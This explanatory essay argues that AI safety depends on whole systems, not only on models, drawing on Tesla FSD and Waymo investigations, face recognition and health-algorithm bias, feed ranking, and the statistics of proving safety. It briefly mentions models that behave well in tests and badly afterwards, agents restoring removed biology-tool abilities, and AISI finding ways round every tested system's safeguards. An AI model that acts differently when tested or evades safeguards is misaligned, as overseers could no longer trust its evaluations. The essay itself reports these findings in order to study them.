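Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and pioneer of system safety, distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability is how consistently a component does its job. Safety depends on how all the components, including the operators and the procedures they follow, behave together in a particular setting. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied her work to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the first international safety report. Dobbe objected that the report defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, as if a model could be safe by itself.

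The reliability of a component doesn't determine whether the whole system is safe. In Dobbe's example, face recognition is accurate but dangerous because the people using it want to marginalise a group. Airlines can fly safely with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because pilots train for sudden changes and get new measurements during the flight. A bad forecast therefore usually leads to financial losses rather than deaths.

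The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Suppose two hospitals use the same chatbot, which gets 98 out of 100 drug doses right. In the first, a pharmacist checks every dose and will probably catch the two mistakes. The second connects the chatbot directly to its infusion pumps, so the same mistakes could kill someone.

Dobbe also thinks the report understated developers' responsibility by describing malfunctions as causes of "unintended" harm. Once a company knows that its chatbot invents facts, it can foresee that some users will believe them. He says it is often unrealistic to expect ordinary users to spot such faults, and that those who build and deploy the system should be responsible.

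Dobbe still thinks general-purpose AI, including chatbots, is harder to make safe than other software, because of what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions. When something goes wrong, they tend to add a patch because rethinking the whole design would cost more. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to understand. Leveson finds the most serious problems where nobody knows what the software should or should not do.

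Dobbe calls generative AI "the epitome of the curse of flexibility". Even the developers of a large model don't fully understand how it works, and they are far removed from the nurse or police officer who will use it. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that people should build simpler models for many safety-critical jobs.

Dobbe's view is therefore close to Marcus's preference for specialised systems, although Dobbe starts from the setting rather than the model. Engineers work out what a system must never do in a particular setting, then design each part to prevent it, which they can't do for a model with no particular setting.

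The best reply to Dobbe is that some dangers don't depend on where a model is used. A model that can explain how to make a virus more infectious can do so in a school, an office or a bedroom, where a hospital's procedures won't help. It therefore makes sense for developers to test for some abilities and limit them before release. Dobbe accepts that such measures can make a model more reliable, but not that they prove it safe.

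### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, also think most safety work belongs outside the model. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades as people found uses for them and organisations adapted. They expect AI's benefits and risks to come mainly from how people use it.

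Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving away a password. The criminal might use a model to write a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. The model has no information about whether the email is for fraud or marketing, because only the criminal knows the rest of the plan. A developer could block all persuasive emails, but that would also block honest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more trust in email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which also work against messages written by people.

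This argument is weaker for agents. A criminal could ask one agent to search social media for targets, write the emails and use the stolen passwords. The agent would then have most of the context that a model writing a single email lacks, so its developer would have a better chance of detecting the fraud. A careful criminal could still split the work among several agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor also show that a narrow system can fail badly when it moves from testing to use. Epic, an American medical records company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made.

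Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two other kinds of narrow AI, self-driving cars and social media feeds. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually tell that the product failed, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. They think this helps explain why the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which had worse safety records. Harm from a social media feed is much harder to trace to its cause, and companies have had less reason to change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. On this view, how easily people can trace a harm matters more than how many tasks the system can do.

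They are most sceptical about the danger that worries Bengio and Russell, that an AI will pursue the wrong goal until it causes a catastrophe. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether it is greater than zero. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do.

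That works if faults show up early, when little is at stake. It works less well for a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, and some models can already tell when researchers are testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think better AI will also help detect it. The forum essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that superintelligent AI would change the world far more than earlier technologies did, which makes alignment and governance urgent.

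In November 2026 the pair restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), as they announced a new research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They don't think it can do so yet, partly because expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. They see alignment as one of several defences and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

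Kapoor and colleagues also criticise resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans". Earlier the same year, Cummings had called any claim that AI drives better than people false, because every self-driving service relies on remote human operators. Cummings's objection concerns the software alone, whereas crash figures measure the cars and their remote staff together. Those figures can show that a robotaxi service is safer than human drivers without showing that its software would be safer without that staff.

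### Where AlphaFold belongs

Anyone who sorts AI by generality has to decide what counts as general. Marcus and the 2026 safety report classify AlphaFold differently, although they may be referring to different versions. The version that became famous in 2021 predicted a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

The larger disagreement is over whether to judge how general a system is by its uses or its outputs. The safety report counts uses, and scientists can adapt protein models to predict how proteins interact, find where a drug might bind or design new molecules. Counting outputs makes AlphaFold 3 look narrow, but it could also make a language model look narrow, because a language model only predicts text.

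*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) divides AI systems by whether they are conversational rather than by how general they are. It says chatbots cause new kinds of harm, including overreliance and effects on people's relationships, and calls for more AI systems that don't work through conversation. AlphaFold 3 and a Tesla's driving software would then be in the same group.

### Biology models that cannot hold a conversation

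Specialised biology models are a problem for anyone who judges an AI system's risk by whether it can hold a conversation. Some can design proteins or predict how a virus might mutate, which could help scientists make a vaccine or help someone make a weapon. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wanted to build a biological weapon would need only a model with powerful biological abilities. The article accepts that other dangers, such as loss of control, depend on more general AI.

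*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 such tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Researchers examined 57 of the most advanced and rated 13 "Red", meaning of high concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Eight of those 13 were fully open-source, so anyone could download and modify them.

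Chatbots and biology tools seem to help different people. At a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants worried that language models would give many more people the knowledge to do harm, while others thought specialised tools might increase what experts could achieve. Zakaria (2026) warns in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools could help someone develop a new pathogen or get round existing countermeasures.

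Steph Guerra of RAND said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She was more concerned about open-source tools and data than about drug companies' proprietary ones. Many AI-generated designs also fail in the laboratory. For defence, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on checking who buys the necessary materials and screening their orders. Those checks could work whether the buyer got help from a biology model, a chatbot or a textbook, though a new design might be harder to recognise.

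General-purpose agents may also reduce the expertise needed to use these tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, reports in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents can already choose and operate several biology tools at a basic level. It also warns that agents may become able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software, or restore abilities that its developers removed.

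## How AI in cars and other products has failed and whom it has harmed

Marcus's preference for specialised AI depends on the idea that a system with a fixed task can do only a limited range of harm. Cars, police forces, hospitals and social media apps have used such systems for years, so there is plenty of evidence to test it. The evidence supports the idea well for the kinds of harm these systems cause, but less well for the number of people a single fault can affect.

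### When a Tesla's cameras cannot see

In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. It had reports of four crashes, including one in November 2023 in which a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. This investigation concerns information the car failed to give drivers, whereas NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot centred on inattentive drivers.

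A low sun can turn part of a camera's picture white, hiding whatever is there. Fog and dust scatter light, so a pale car ahead fades into a pale background. People have the same trouble, but they usually notice that they can't see and slow down. A driving network produces steering commands from bad images just as it does from good ones, so Tesla needs a system that detects when the images are too poor and warns the driver in time to take over. NHTSA calls this the degradation detection system. Tesla developed it in mid-2021, when it began removing radar, whose longer waves pass through fog and dust much more easily than light does.

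By March 2026 NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, and it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. At 60 miles an hour a car travels 88 feet a second, so a driver with one second's warning will probably hit the obstacle before the brakes have much effect. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

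Tesla started work on a better detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9" crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Even in those three, an earlier warning would have prevented the crash only if the driver had reacted to it. NHTSA has doubts about the updated detector too, and in March it did not yet know which cars had received it.

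There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying every crash with FSD on, and NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is looking into six more recent incidents that may be related.

The latest official document on the case is NHTSA's letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which contains 24 requests. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer detect hazards properly, or that they were supposed to step in. It asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asked about Tesla's public statements, including one by Elon Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post with a video that described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

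If Tesla's detector reacted to every patch of haze, it would catch more of the dangerous cases, but it would also slow the car unnecessarily, and drivers would learn to ignore the warning. A bank makes the same trade-off when it decides how suspicious a payment must look before its fraud model blocks it. NHTSA has asked for the detector's hits, misses and false alarms, which would show how Tesla made that trade-off, and for any changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking.

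The request that has attracted the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document is not public, but Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title alone, perhaps correctly, that Tesla knew radar would catch what cameras miss. Musk had earlier told Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed at the time and ordinary radar made the system worse by adding noise. The editor disputes this because high-resolution radars are now widely available.

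Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting removes the problem of glare, and NHTSA has asked for the test results. The technique seems less likely to help with thick dust, which blocks light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla intended to issue a recall for each change it had made and, if not, why. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

### Red lights and railway crossings

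NHTSA opened the second investigation, into traffic violations, in October 2025. It had 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Reuters' *U.S. probes driver assistance software in 2.9 million Tesla vehicles* (2025). In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD drove through a red light into the junction and hit another vehicle. A driver in Houston had complained in 2024 that his car went through red lights and stopped at green ones, and that Tesla staff had seen it do so on a test drive.

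By 3 December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and 4 media reports, some of which may describe the same incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The investigation covers running red lights, driving on the wrong side of the road, going straight from a turn-only lane and ignoring signals at railway crossings.

These failures at red lights are in some ways more surprising than the crashes in glare, because red lights are designed to be easy to see and stopping at them is among the first things a learner driver is taught. The failures are also easy to classify, since anyone watching the video can tell whether the light was red.

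It is less clear what the driver could have done. If a Tesla waiting at a red light starts to move, the driver has very little time to notice the mistake and brake. NHTSA asked Tesla to say for every crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and what the car had shown the driver about what it would do next. Under the Level 2 arrangement the driver is responsible either way, but a driver who can't tell what the car is about to do can't supervise it well.

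Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to respond, EVMagz reported. CBT News still listed the red-light investigation as active after NHTSA upgraded the visibility case in March. The red-light investigation was then at the preliminary stage. The problem at railway crossings may have outlasted several software updates. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, relays a driver's account that their car, running the then-latest version of FSD, failed to stop at an active crossing in August and nearly drove into a train. One driver's account is weak evidence of how often this happens.

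### Fatal crashes in federal filings

Carmakers must report serious crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, if driver assistance was on shortly before the crash. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, has searched these reports for deaths that the public had not connected with Tesla's software, and keeps a list in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026). *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a record 236 Tesla crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal.

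Some of the crashes look like failures at basic driving. In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). Another Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a school board member (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on in both cases.

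Two more people died in Teslas that had stopped on freeways. Lambert (2026) reports in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* that one died in Mesa, Arizona, when another vehicle hit a stationary Model 3 from behind, and the other died in Florida a few weeks earlier. The cars may have stopped because of phantom braking. They may also have stopped because the drivers weren't responding to warnings, in which case a safety measure went wrong. Popa (2026) points out in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons from the filings, so we can't tell which explanation is right. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further deaths and the same problem with redacted records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

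The software was not to blame for every crash on the list. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver was reportedly using driver assistance, and NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 into Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. This overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A filing that driver assistance was on would have been much the same whether the driver or the software caused the crash.

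*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that Teslas using driver assistance had 950 crashes in which airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, 414 of them off the highway. Both the highway and non-highway figures had more than doubled in a year. Tesla owners were also driving many more miles with FSD, particularly in cities, so the totals alone can't show that the software has become more dangerous.

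### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

A robotaxi has no driver to correct its mistakes, and Tesla's cars have made some fairly ordinary ones. In April 2026, a robotaxi in Dallas missed a turn and tried to pull over on a highway, and a person had to intervene, according to the OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Malfunctions on Dallas Highway, Raising Safety Concerns*, a machine-written entry in an incident database. The passenger felt unsafe, but the entry mentions no injury.

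In September someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, submitting three videos. The agency opened a review on 9 October, covering about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes, and the agency has not yet established whether the allegation is true. School zones are hard for driving software because the limit often applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing, so a car can read the sign correctly and still apply the wrong limit.

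NHTSA began auditing the safety certification of Tesla's Cybercabs on the day they entered service (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A passenger in a Model Y robotaxi could in principle reach the controls, but a Cybercab has none, so its passenger has to rely on the software and Tesla's remote staff.

Waymo has far more driverless experience, and its cars still make mistakes that a human driver would find hard to explain. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on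 city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Several Waymos went into the same closure, which is not surprising because they run the same software. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, so someone who handles glare badly is a danger in only one car. Millions of Teslas may share a weakness in glare, and thousands of them could be driving into a low sun at once on a clear winter evening. Each crash would hurt only people in or near the cars involved, but together the crashes could hurt many people before anyone noticed what they had in common.

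Shared software also makes some faults easier to deal with. Waymo could take all its driverless cars off the freeway with one decision, and a Tesla update can reach cars across the country in days, faster than anyone could retrain three million drivers. But an update can't add radar to a car built without it, so if the visibility problem is in the sensors, Tesla will face a much more expensive repair.

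### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Face recognition errors are just as easy to identify, because the person in the picture is either the suspect or someone else. In 2018 a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. Police ran a still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who had not been in the shop. Officers arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

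The software's mistake would have done little harm if the police had treated the match as a lead and checked where Williams was that day. Instead, they showed his photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had only watched the video, and the contractor picked him out. This added little new evidence, because the software had already selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video. In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to stop arresting people based on a face recognition match alone. Dobbe's point about the whole system applies here, because Detroit reduced the danger by changing police procedure, which did not require changing the software.

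Williams is Black, and there is good evidence that false matches affect some racial groups more than others. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. Many had false match rates 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The gap varied widely between algorithms and was small in some of the most accurate. The figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but they let police forces compare companies' products.

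### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A system can also do its task well and still cause harm if the task is a poor substitute for what people want. American hospitals and insurers use software to choose which patients get extra help, such as more nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large hospital. The software gave every patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically put forward those in the top 3 per cent.

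Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with 26 per cent more chronic illnesses at the cut-off for automatic selection. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's cost of care, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The algorithm learned this pattern and treated lower spending as better health. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 18 to 47 per cent.

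The researchers found this bias because they had the patients' medical records and could compare the algorithm's scores with how ill people were. Testing how well it predicted costs, which was its task, would not have revealed the bias, because it did so about equally well for both groups. Race was not among its inputs either. Patients could not have found the bias themselves, since a person who isn't offered a nurse can't know that the software would have picked someone healthier.

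Health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates that Obermeyer and colleagues cite. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent. This is probably the episode's best argument for narrow AI, because once someone had found the wrong target, there was only one to change.

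### What feeds do to the people who use them

Feed ranking has the same weakness on a larger scale, since it predicts what people will respond to and not what is good for them. The most thoroughly examined individual case is Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in 2017. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, about 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The coroner concluded in 2022 that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the platforms' algorithms had supplied some of this material without her asking for it.

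To measure how feeds affect people in general, which an inquest into one death can't do, researchers need to change some people's feeds and leave others alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days, their software moved posts expressing hostility towards political opponents up or down the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale in each case. The researchers say a change of this size normally takes about three years in the United States.

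A two-point change is small for one person, who would be unlikely to notice it, but it could matter across a large part of an electorate. Investigators could not locate the harm as they can after a car crash. But it isn't certain that ranking has lasting political effects. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in polarisation. The two results are compatible because a chronological feed changes everything a person sees, including the amount of political and untrustworthy content, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of hostile posts.

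Guess and colleagues also needed Meta's cooperation, which few researchers can get. Piccardi and colleagues did not need X's cooperation because they used a browser extension that reordered posts on the user's own computer.

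## Whether safety can be measured

Tesla's growing count of airbag crashes is hard to judge without knowing how far the cars drove. Safety researchers call this amount of use "exposure." For cars, they usually measure it in miles, which odometers record and governments have tracked for decades. Chatbots have no agreed unit of exposure, which is one reason people argue about their safety with so few numbers.

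### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has a death rate of r per mile, and every mile carries the same small risk. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r. For n miles it is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r, the fleet must drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate r would have had only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

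n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

In 2016, the research institute RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Americans were driving nearly 3 trillion miles a year, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

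The current US rate gives much the same answer. It was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), so the fleet would need to drive 272 million miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. That distance grows as human drivers become safer, and estimates of the 2026 rate vary. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first six months, which would lower it to 267 million.

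These distances assume no deaths. A single death raises the requirement from 272 million miles to about 430 million. If the cars are only slightly safer than people, they need to drive much further to show it. Over 5 billion miles, human driving would lead to about 55 deaths at the 2025 rate, and a fleet that was 20 per cent safer would have about 44. Chance can easily move a count of 44 by six or seven either way, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing.

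Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. RAND put the rate at 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires less than 4 million miles without an injury.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the fleet as a single, unchanging driver, but a software update in effect replaces that driver. An update can also change where people use the software. The share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 32 per cent in 2024 to 37 per cent in 2025, which Tesla attributes to the release of version 13. Tesla owners drove about 700 million miles with FSD in the third quarter of 2025, so one version could cover 272 million miles in about five weeks. Waymo took until mid-2026 to drive that far without a human driver, and it changed its software many times along the way. A company can argue that an update changed very little and that the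 old miles still count, but it has to show this with simulation and engineers' judgement.

The assumption that every mile carries the same risk is also doubtful. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) explains that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software failures are systematic. They have a definite cause, and they recur whenever that cause is present until someone changes the design. A car that can't detect a pale lorry in fog will fail every time it encounters one, and a hundred million miles of driving in Arizona sunshine won't reveal the problem.

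In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, the safety engineer Phil Koopman called RAND's paper dated because researchers have since found many limits to such calculations. Another participant defended its main conclusion, that test driving could not reasonably show that automated cars are safer than human drivers, even on a measure as crude as deaths per mile. The conclusion was fair in 2016, when developers had only test fleets. Paying passengers and Tesla owners have since provided far more miles than any test programme could.

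### Waymo's 82 per cent and Tesla's 40 to 69 per cent

In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported that November. At RAND's national rate, people driving the same distance would have had around 200 injuries, so chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

Tesla's strongest figures come from the dashboard it prepared for European regulators. In North America, cars using FSD had fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The reduction was 69 per cent on main roads, 50 per cent on busier town streets and 40 per cent on small local roads.

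| | Waymo | Tesla FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | Crashes with an injury | Major collisions |
| Compared with | Comparable human drivers | Manually driven Teslas with active safety features |
| Who can prevent a crash | The software, with some remote help | The software and the driver |
| Who decides when to use it | The company | The driver, trip by trip |

The last two rows make Waymo's figure easier to interpret. When a Tesla driver brakes to correct a mistake by FSD, the dashboard records a safe mile with FSD on. Tesla accepts that the driver's ability to take over contributes to its results. The range of 40 to 69 per cent therefore describes a person and a computer driving together, so it can't show how safely the same software would drive a robotaxi.

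Tesla drivers also choose when to turn FSD on. Highways made up 63 per cent of FSD miles but 46 per cent of manual miles in comparable Teslas, and highways have fewer collisions per mile. Tesla therefore compares each type of road separately, but it says it cannot yet split its fleet's data by traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, such as a turn across oncoming cars.

Suppose, for example, that Teslas have one major collision per 10 million miles in good weather and four in bad weather, whether or not FSD is on. If 5 per cent of FSD miles and 25 per cent of manual miles are in bad weather, the overall rates will be 1.15 with FSD and 1.75 without. FSD would appear 34 per cent safer without being any safer. Weather would need a much stronger effect to produce a 69 per cent gap, so it probably can't explain Tesla's best result. Combined with traffic and darkness,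 it might explain a good part of the 40 per cent gap. Tesla describes its comparisons as associations, not estimates of what FSD causes.

If drivers keep turning FSD off in the rain, data from another 2 billion miles will have the same bias. Tesla could remove it by recording the weather and traffic on each trip, or by asking volunteers to use FSD on randomly chosen days.

Tesla tried to control conditions more closely in Europe, where its staff ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities and recorded results by weather and time of day. The software passed over 99 per cent of the tests, with no safety-critical events. At roundabouts, it passed 98.9 per cent of 6,974 attempts and failed about 77. Tesla's engineering cars also covered 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla blamed on FSD. This is limited evidence of safety, because at RAND's American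 injury rate, ordinary drivers would have a slightly better than even chance of covering the same distance without an injury.

Waymo's figure has weaknesses too. The company did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it treats as comparable. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing from the human total, though this matters less for injuries than for scrapes. The journalist David Zipper argued in Bloomberg in January 2026 that we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. That is a reasonable position on deaths, because Waymo has only just driven far enough to show that its cars are safer on that measure if they had been in no fatal crashes. The 82 per cent reduction in injuries is large enough that the estimate could be wrong by a fair amount and Waymo would still have an advantage.

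### The senators' objections to Tesla's public statistics

Tesla makes bolder claims to the public than to European regulators. Its finance chief reportedly said a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes. In June 2026, after a Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA asking it to examine such claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

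The senators objected that Tesla had compared different kinds of crash. It counted crashes of its own cars in which an airbag deployed, but for other cars it used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are less severe. This would make Teslas look safer even if they were only as safe as other cars. The senators pointed out that federal data on airbag crashes were also available.

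They also objected that Tesla had compared its fairly new cars with all vehicles on American roads. Comparing new cars with old ones can mislead, because it credits FSD with the benefits of emergency braking and other features that work when FSD is off. On Tesla's own dashboard, FSD's rate of major collisions on main roads was 69 per cent lower than that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features, but 90 per cent lower than that of early Teslas without them. The manually driven cars with those features therefore had only about a third of the collision rate of the older ones.

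The other two objections concern crashes that Tesla may not count. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA requires a report if it was on within 30 seconds. If a driver sees the car drifting towards a barrier and takes control six seconds before hitting it, Tesla's FSD total would not include the crash. Tesla also relies on cars to send their own data, which a badly damaged car may be unable to do. The senators say this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

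The first two objections don't apply to the 40 to 69 per cent figures, because Tesla compared its own cars with and without FSD. Lost data could still affect both groups. The time window matters more, because a crash that FSD caused could be counted in the manual total.

### Why 30 million conversations might not be enough

Chatbot developers would first have to decide what to count. A conversation can be one question about spelling or three hours about a divorce. If a company's users start asking for more birthday messages, its rate of harm per conversation will fall, even though anyone asking for medical advice is in as much danger as before. Tesla's figures similarly depend on the share of miles driven on highways, but Tesla can at least separate highways from town streets.

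Safety is also harder to measure for a chatbot because it has no operating domain. For a car, a safety requirement can set a measurable limit on how hard a lane change may force another driver to brake or swerve. Khlaaf proposes defining an operating domain for each use of a general-purpose model.

Suppose a developer ignores all this and wants to show only that its chatbot gives a harmful answer in fewer than one in 10 million conversations. Even at that rate, if 1.2 billion people each had ten conversations a week, there would be 1,200 harmful answers every week. The formula for cars also works here. With r at one in 10 million, the developer needs about 30 million conversations without a harmful answer.

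Someone also has to grade the 30 million conversations. At two minutes each, people would need a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work for one person. A second AI model could grade them much faster but would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would produce about 3,000 false alarms, while a chatbot right at the limit would have given about three harmful answers. If the grading model missed half of the harmful answers, the developer would need 60 million conversations.

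People might also disagree about which answers are safe. Suppose someone asks whether to worry about a headache after a fall, and the chatbot lists the warning signs and suggests waiting until morning. One doctor might call that sensible and another might call it dangerous. If two graders reviewed 30 million conversations and disagreed about one in 1,000, there would be 30,000 disputed cases, and the result would depend mostly on how the developer settled them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as evaluation without a stable ground truth. Testers often respond by showing that a system is no worse than the people or software already doing the job, but Lee and colleagues point out that those people or software may never have passed a formal test either.

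The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. That is reasonable for ordinary users but not for attackers, who look for the rare request that works and then repeat it or share it online. A failure that occurs once in 10 million ordinary conversations can occur nearly every time for someone who knows the trick, so testers often measure how long an expert takes to break the safeguards. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finding a general way around the safeguards took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

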